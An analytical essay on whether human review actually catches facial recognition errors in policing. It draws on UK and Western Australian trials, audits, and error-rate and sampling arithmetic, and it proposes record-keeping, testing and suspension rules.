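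In Australia, the authorities have pledged that technology alone will never identify a person. This means a person must make the final decision, but it doesn't require that person to be good at comparing faces. Australian passport officers with years of experience would have met this requirement, even though they approved one false photograph in seven. The Identity Verification Services Act 2023, which covers the federal government's face-matching services, sets a stronger limit. It generally allows one-to-one checks with consent, and reserves one-to-many searches for protecting people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers. The Act doesn't stop state police from searching their own databases.

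### How oversight can protect a bad system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He says the policies also do harm, because they let agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by promising that a person will catch the errors. They also give suppliers and managers a defence and the public a false sense of security.

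British officials cite human review as a safeguard. The Home Office says that two people look at every match from the national database. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, told the Home Office that he supports live facial recognition "with a real police officer making the final decision", along with legal safeguards and independent oversight. Neither statement includes evidence of how many wrong matches human reviewers reject.

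Green's claim that people can't perform oversight is too strong for face matching. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers rejected about 79% of the hardest false positives and 91% of the easier ones. A candidate list also needs a reviewer, since the top-ranked face is often wrong. But Green's conclusion about legitimacy still holds if an agency buys or keeps a system because it overestimates how well reviewers perform.

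In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the system had told a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. Operators misread the situation, and accounts of the accident emphasised their error.

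The Metropolitan Police's policy is that officers should generally approach someone after a facial recognition alert unless they have a reason not to. They have seconds to find one while judging a face that the software selected as a close likeness. If the stop is wrong, the force can say that the officer made the final decision.

This doesn't excuse everything officers do. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson doubted that he was the wanted man but still threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. The software didn't force them to do that. A fair investigation has to examine what each person could have done differently with the time and information they had.

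### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green would make the institution responsible rather than simply remove the human. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable and that its planned form of oversight works, and then submit that case to democratic review. It couldn't use the system without that evidence.

Langer and colleagues consider how to test whether human oversight works. An auditor could use a checklist to see whether staff have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This costs little, but an agency can tick every box without catching errors. Alternatively, the auditor could have staff oversee a system for a set time and count how many of its faulty outputs they notice and correct.

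These tests take time and expertise, and a result from one setting may not apply in another. An agency would also have to decide when to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For facial recognition, however, a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer, which wouldn't prompt an experiment.

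Face matching is also easier to test than many uses of AI. Langer and colleagues warn that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so auditors may disagree about what counts as an error. In face matching, testers can use images of people whose identities are known to establish whether each match is right. Police forces therefore have less excuse to skip a study because of its cost than, for example, employers who need to check whether a hiring system is fair.

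People outside the police can also ask for this proof. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) gives them questions for judging whether live, retrospective and mobile searches in England and Wales are ethical and legal. They can answer these questions properly only if the police release test results and records of use.

### The case for bans and strict limits

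In Big Brother Watch's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*, Jasleen Chaggar makes the campaigners' main objection to the technology, that it treats every passer-by as a suspect who has to prove they are not on a list. Human review would not answer this objection even if reviewers caught every error, because the intrusion happens when the camera scans people, before an officer sees an alert.

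A correct match can also lead to an unnecessary stop. According to the Home Office, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. Police may still have had good reason to stop the other 79, since they have to manage such offenders. But those stops depended on who was put on the watchlist, and comparing faces more carefully would not have changed that.

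Big Brother Watch wants the government to halt the expansion of facial recognition until safeguards are in place. It objects less to retrospective searches, which it says may have a place if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints. This distinction is coherent because a search after a crime starts from evidence about one person, although it still compares that person with millions of others.

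Opponents of a ban argue that it would also prevent arrests. The Home Office credits the fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in six months, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites a 10.5% fall in crime from the previous year, but without a comparison with similar areas, this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall. The number of arrests also doesn't show how many of these people police would have found without the cameras.

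POST reports that 64% of people in Home Office research supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, so public opinion doesn't clearly favour a ban. Big Brother Watch points to the objections in the consultation, but people choose whether to respond to one, which makes it a poor measure of general opinion. Even so, majority support in a survey doesn't settle what rights the minority should keep.

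### National standards and a regulator

Police leaders want forces to follow the same rules. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) describes a study by the consultancy Leapwise, which counted 613 deployments of live facial recognition (LFR) in England and Wales from 2015 to September 2025, three-quarters of them in 2024 and 2025. Leapwise argues for a national body to coordinate the expansion. Al Murray, director of PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, told the Home Office that a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently and responsibly.

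The practical case for national standards is good. A small force may not have anyone who can design a matching test, and 43 forces shouldn't each have to test the same algorithm. A person's protection also shouldn't depend on which force's area they are in. HMICFRS found that some forces had established policies while others relied heavily on limited national guidance, and it too recommends national standards.

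But a common standard can spread mistakes as well as good practice. When police chiefs lowered the threshold on the national database in 2024, the change affected every force that searched it. Someone outside the police therefore needs to be able to see the test results behind national standards and challenge the settings.

Commentators also disagree about where to set out the rules. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes putting the general rules, oversight and main safeguards in an act of Parliament, and the details in secondary instruments that ministers can update more quickly. Quicker updates suit a technology whose error rates change from year to year. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them. Parliament could meet both concerns by requiring independent authorisation,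 corroboration and published tests in the act, and leaving the accuracy standards to a code.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, wants a single regulator for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. At present, a complaint about one search could involve the data protection regulator (the ICO), the biometrics commissioner, the equality commission and the police complaints system. The ICO accepts the case for clearer law, but says in *Facial recognition in policing* that data protection law should remain the foundation and that the regulators' roles must fit together.

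Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, told Biometric Update that having a regulator is "no guarantee of success". He now holds a post at Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops, so he has an interest in how the rules turn out. But *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* gives an example that is hard to dismiss. A High Court judge gave the Metropolitan Police "months rather than years" to revise their policy on keeping custody photographs. By Sampson's count, that was 170 months ago, and the ICO has just found that another force still keeps photographs for too long when the people in them have no charge or conviction.

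## Checking that human review works

To find out how often its reviewers accept a wrong match, a police force has to measure the software and the reviewers as one process. A regulator can't learn this from the force's policies. The force needs records detailed enough to reconstruct each case, and tests with known answers.

### What to record

The Eurasia Review opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that a case record should show where the suspect's name came from. It should include the original image, the candidate list, the reviewer's judgement and every later step that built on the match. To assess its reviewers, a police force also needs to know what they thought before they saw the algorithm's answer.

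| Item | What to record | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The original, each edited version and a quality rating | Separates poor images from poor reviewing |
| Search | Purpose, software version, threshold or list length, database or watchlist | Shows which settings produced an error |
| Algorithm's result | Every face returned, with its rank and score | Lets someone else repeat the review |
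| First judgement | The reviewer's answer and confidence before seeing the algorithm's result | Shows how well the reviewer does alone |
| Final judgement | The answer after seeing the result, with reasons for overriding it | Shows whether the result corrected the reviewer or misled them |
| Time | When the images appeared and when the reviewer decided | Exposes reviews too quick to be genuine |
| Corroboration | The independent evidence and when the investigator obtained it | Shows whether it came before the arrest |
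| Outcome | Stop, arrest, release or no action, and how officers established the person's identity | Supplies the right answer, if anyone found it |

In a database search, the reviewer can judge the faces before seeing their ranks and scores, and again afterwards. An officer responding to a live alert has no time to judge twice, so the system should record the officer's one decision and how long it took.

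The quality rating matters because a low number of matches can have several causes. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images collected between 2019 and 2024 was unusable for forensic facial recognition. Only 2% of Scottish searches produced a match or lead. Without a quality rating for each search, nobody can tell how much poor images, cautious reviewers or suspects missing from the database contributed to that figure.

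Detailed records also create a privacy problem because they include innocent people's faces. Police in Western Australia delete biometric data after each deployment but keep an alert's details when an investigation or complaint requires them. Under such a rule, the details of a false alert that nobody complains about could be deleted before an outside auditor sees them. A force could instead keep alerts in a restricted archive until the next audit, then delete the images and keep only the counts.

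### Three rates for the whole process

These records allow a force to calculate three rates:

catch rate = false positives that reviewers reject / all false positives they see

lost-match rate = true matches that reviewers reject / all true matches they see

wrongful intervention rate = alerts that lead officers to stop the wrong person / all alerts

The first two rates measure the reviewers. The third also depends on the software. If q is the share of alerts that are false, and officers reach everyone they decide to stop, then:

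wrongful intervention rate = q × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose that 3% of 1,000 alerts are false, and that officers catch 80% of the false alerts but also reject 10% of the true ones. They would stop six innocent people and let 97 correctly matched people go. A force that published only the number of innocent people stopped would reward officers for rejecting alerts, whether or not they could tell the faces apart.

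### Western Australia's nine false alerts

The same errors can look negligible or fairly common depending on the denominator. Western Australia's police tested live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near marked vans. The first-week figures below come from Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The three-month figures come from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, which attributes them to the police. The final figures come from the Western Australia Police Force's own page, *Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

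| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | Over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | About 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The force publishes the 0.00065% figure and says it reflects "a high level of system accuracy". The figure means one false alert for about every 153,000 faces scanned, which is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the van. But the last column shows that about one alert in 32 was wrong.

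When the error rate is false alerts divided by faces scanned, a force can also lower it by scanning in a busier place. In a pilot at London stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was about 0.0003% of scans, the same as the Metropolitan Police's in 2024–25, but 100% of alerts. One alert is too few to judge a system by, but the pilot found no one on the watchlist.

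Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argues that the system's error rate should be based on arrests rather than scans. According to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he says the true rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. He is right that dividing errors by the number of scans makes the system look better than it is. But a court can acquit someone whom the cameras identified correctly, so convictions don't measure whether the matches were correct.

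The force says officers check every alert before they act. Its commissioner, Col Blanch, said none of the trial's nine false alerts led to an arrest and each led to a conversation with the person. If nine is the full count, officers caught no false alerts by comparing the images, and the wrongful intervention rate was the full 3.1%. But the force may count an alert as false only after an officer has spoken to the person, which would leave out any that officers rejected after comparing the images. Also, with only nine cases, officers who normally catch a quarter of false alerts would still miss all nine about 8% of the time.

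The force could settle this by recording one outcome for every alert, including "officer rejected the match" and "person not found". Its published results list 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders, ten welfare checks and nine incorrect alerts. These add up to 287, which leaves about five of the 292 alerts unexplained, or more if the arrests include some of the sex offenders.

Error rates for different groups need their own denominators too. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on who walked past and who was on the watchlist. If each false alert had a 60% chance of involving a Black person, eight or more out of ten would happen about 17% of the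 time, compared with about 0.2% if the chance were 30%. The system deletes the faces that don't trigger an alert, so the force can't work out the chance from its own records.

### What outcomes leave out

Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports one incorrect alert among 61 in the force's early results, from 383,356 scans over 38 deployments, and an accuracy of 99.9997%. But in a test with known answers, the system detected only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the threshold the force used, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

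Both results can be true, because someone on the watchlist who passes without an alert leaves no record. At the test's miss rate, the system's 60 correct alerts in the street would mean that about 118 people on the watchlist had walked past and the system had missed about 58 of them. The force paused its live deployments after identifying potential risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

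Reviewers' mistakes can go unrecorded in the same way. If an officer wrongly rejects a true match, the suspect leaves and the log shows a false alert that the officer caught. If a reviewer overlooks the right face on a candidate list, the log shows a search with no match. If a passport gate accepts an impostor, the daily total includes them like any other traveller.

Complaints are a poor substitute for this missing information. Blanch pointed out that nobody had complained about the nine false alerts, but someone questioned by police for a few minutes may not know how to complain or may not think it worth the trouble.

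### Tests with known answers

To test reviewers of database searches, a police force can reuse old cases in which DNA or other evidence established who the person was without relying on their face. It reruns each search, removes the right person from some of the candidate lists, and mixes the lists into the reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, and a supervisor has to stop any resulting lead before it reaches an investigator.

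A police force can test a live facial recognition system by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. It also needs volunteers who look like people on the list, because without false positives the test can't measure how often reviewers catch them. Volunteers can test passport gates in a similar way.

Solved cases may be easier than the rest, especially if police solved them with facial recognition. The test should therefore include dark and tilted images as well as clear ones. It should also contain roughly the usual share of true matches, since people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare.

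The number of test cases determines how precise the result is. For a catch rate p measured on n false positives, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the catch rate is about 80%, testing with 25 false positives gives a margin of 16 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to ten points takes about 60 false positives, and reducing it to five takes about 250. Each false positive has to be a different pair of faces. If ten reviewers judge the same 25 pairs, the force gets 250 answers but learns little about how its reviewers would do on other faces.

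### What British auditors found

Police forces in England and Wales must audit 1% of their retrospective search records. LBC gives figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council that HMICFRS included in its 2026 report.

| Audit return | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who couldn't access the Police National Database | 2 |
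| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The figures add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales. If each force is counted only once, 12 audited at least the required number of files, and the other 31 either didn't or couldn't show that they had. The inspectorate wants officials to review the audit requirements by the end of June 2027. According to Biometric Update, it also found some improvement in internal monitoring and singled out the FaceReveal software that West Yorkshire Police use to manage and analyse their searches.

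The ICO reported in August 2026 on five audits of police forces: one of South Wales and Gwent together, and one each of Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. It made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update. The most urgent problems concerned senior oversight, staff training, records of personal data, the source and retention of images, and checks for accuracy and bias. The forces did better on live facial recognition than on retrospective searches.

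The ICO's auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. A rating of "reasonable" assurance based on this work does not show how often human reviewers catch the system's wrong matches.

In November 2026, Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reported on the audit of the Metropolitan Police. The ICO made 29 more recommendations. Eighteen were about retrospective searches, including all three marked urgent. The ICO also found that the force didn't officially record how many staff had completed their training in live facial recognition. Without that record, the force can't compare the catch rates of trained and untrained officers.

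### How many files an audit needs

Even a force that follows the 1% rule may learn very little from it. Suppose that a force runs 1,000 searches a year, audits ten at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n clean files is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that the force can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

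For ten files, p is 25.9%, so more than a quarter of the force's searches could contain an error and the audit would still have a 5% chance of finding none. A clean audit of 300 files lowers the limit to 1%. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by n.

The number of files audited matters far more than the percentage. A force with 25,000 searches a year would audit 250 under the same rule, and if it found no errors, it could rule out error rates above 1.2%. The small force would have to audit 30% of its searches to do slightly better. Several small forces could combine their samples if they use the same software and procedures, but a good average could hide a high error rate at one force.

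These limits assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who compares the same two faces may make the same mistake as the reviewer. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, finding none in 300 files rules out only error rates above about 2%.

A random sample may also miss the searches that matter most, those that produce a lead someone acts on. If 2% of searches produce a lead, as in Scotland, a force that runs 1,000 searches a year has about 20 leads, and ten random files would have an 82% chance of containing none of them. The force should audit all 20 leads, along with a random sample of the searches that ended without one.

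### When to retrain, change the threshold or stop

An agency should write down its limit on false alerts before it sees the results. Limiting the share of alerts that are false would protect people better than limiting false alerts as a share of faces scanned. In November 2025, the Home Office tested live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at the port of Holyhead in Wales, with a target false alert rate of 0.1%. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports no incorrect alerts among about 7,500 faces, and two interventions. If the target referred to faces scanned, it would have allowed seven or eight false alerts alongside those two interventions. In Western Australia, the same target would have allowed about 1,380 false alerts instead of nine.

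The right response to a bad result depends on its cause:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers skip records or pass on leads without the required warnings | Retrain them and check their next cases |
| One reviewer does badly on test cases | Retest with new faces, then move them to other work if the result is the same |
| Most reviewers' catch rates fall together | Look for a change in the software, images or screen, and test a stricter threshold |
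| The system misses too many volunteers on the watchlist | Check the cameras and watchlist photographs before testing a lower threshold |
| False alerts exceed the limit, or one group has far more of them | Suspend use until tests identify the fault |
| Police arrest someone on a match without corroboration | Suspend arrests based on searches in that unit and review its earlier cases |
| Records are too incomplete to calculate the rates | Suspend use until the force can measure it |

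Retraining is reserved for failures of procedure because short courses have done little to improve people's ability to match faces. The minimum acceptable catch rate can be set using the margin of error. If a force justified its system by claiming that reviewers catch 80% of false positives, but they catch fewer than 70% in a test with 60 false positives, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

A force shouldn't base its limit for false alerts only on its own past results. At London's 2024–25 error rate, three or more false alerts in 100 would be rare enough to justify suspending a deployment. At Western Australia's rate, this many would occur about 60% of the time. A looser limit would help the Western Australian force avoid frequent suspensions, but it would also weaken the check on a system that makes more mistakes. The force would do better to test a stricter match threshold and find out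 how many correct alerts it would lose.
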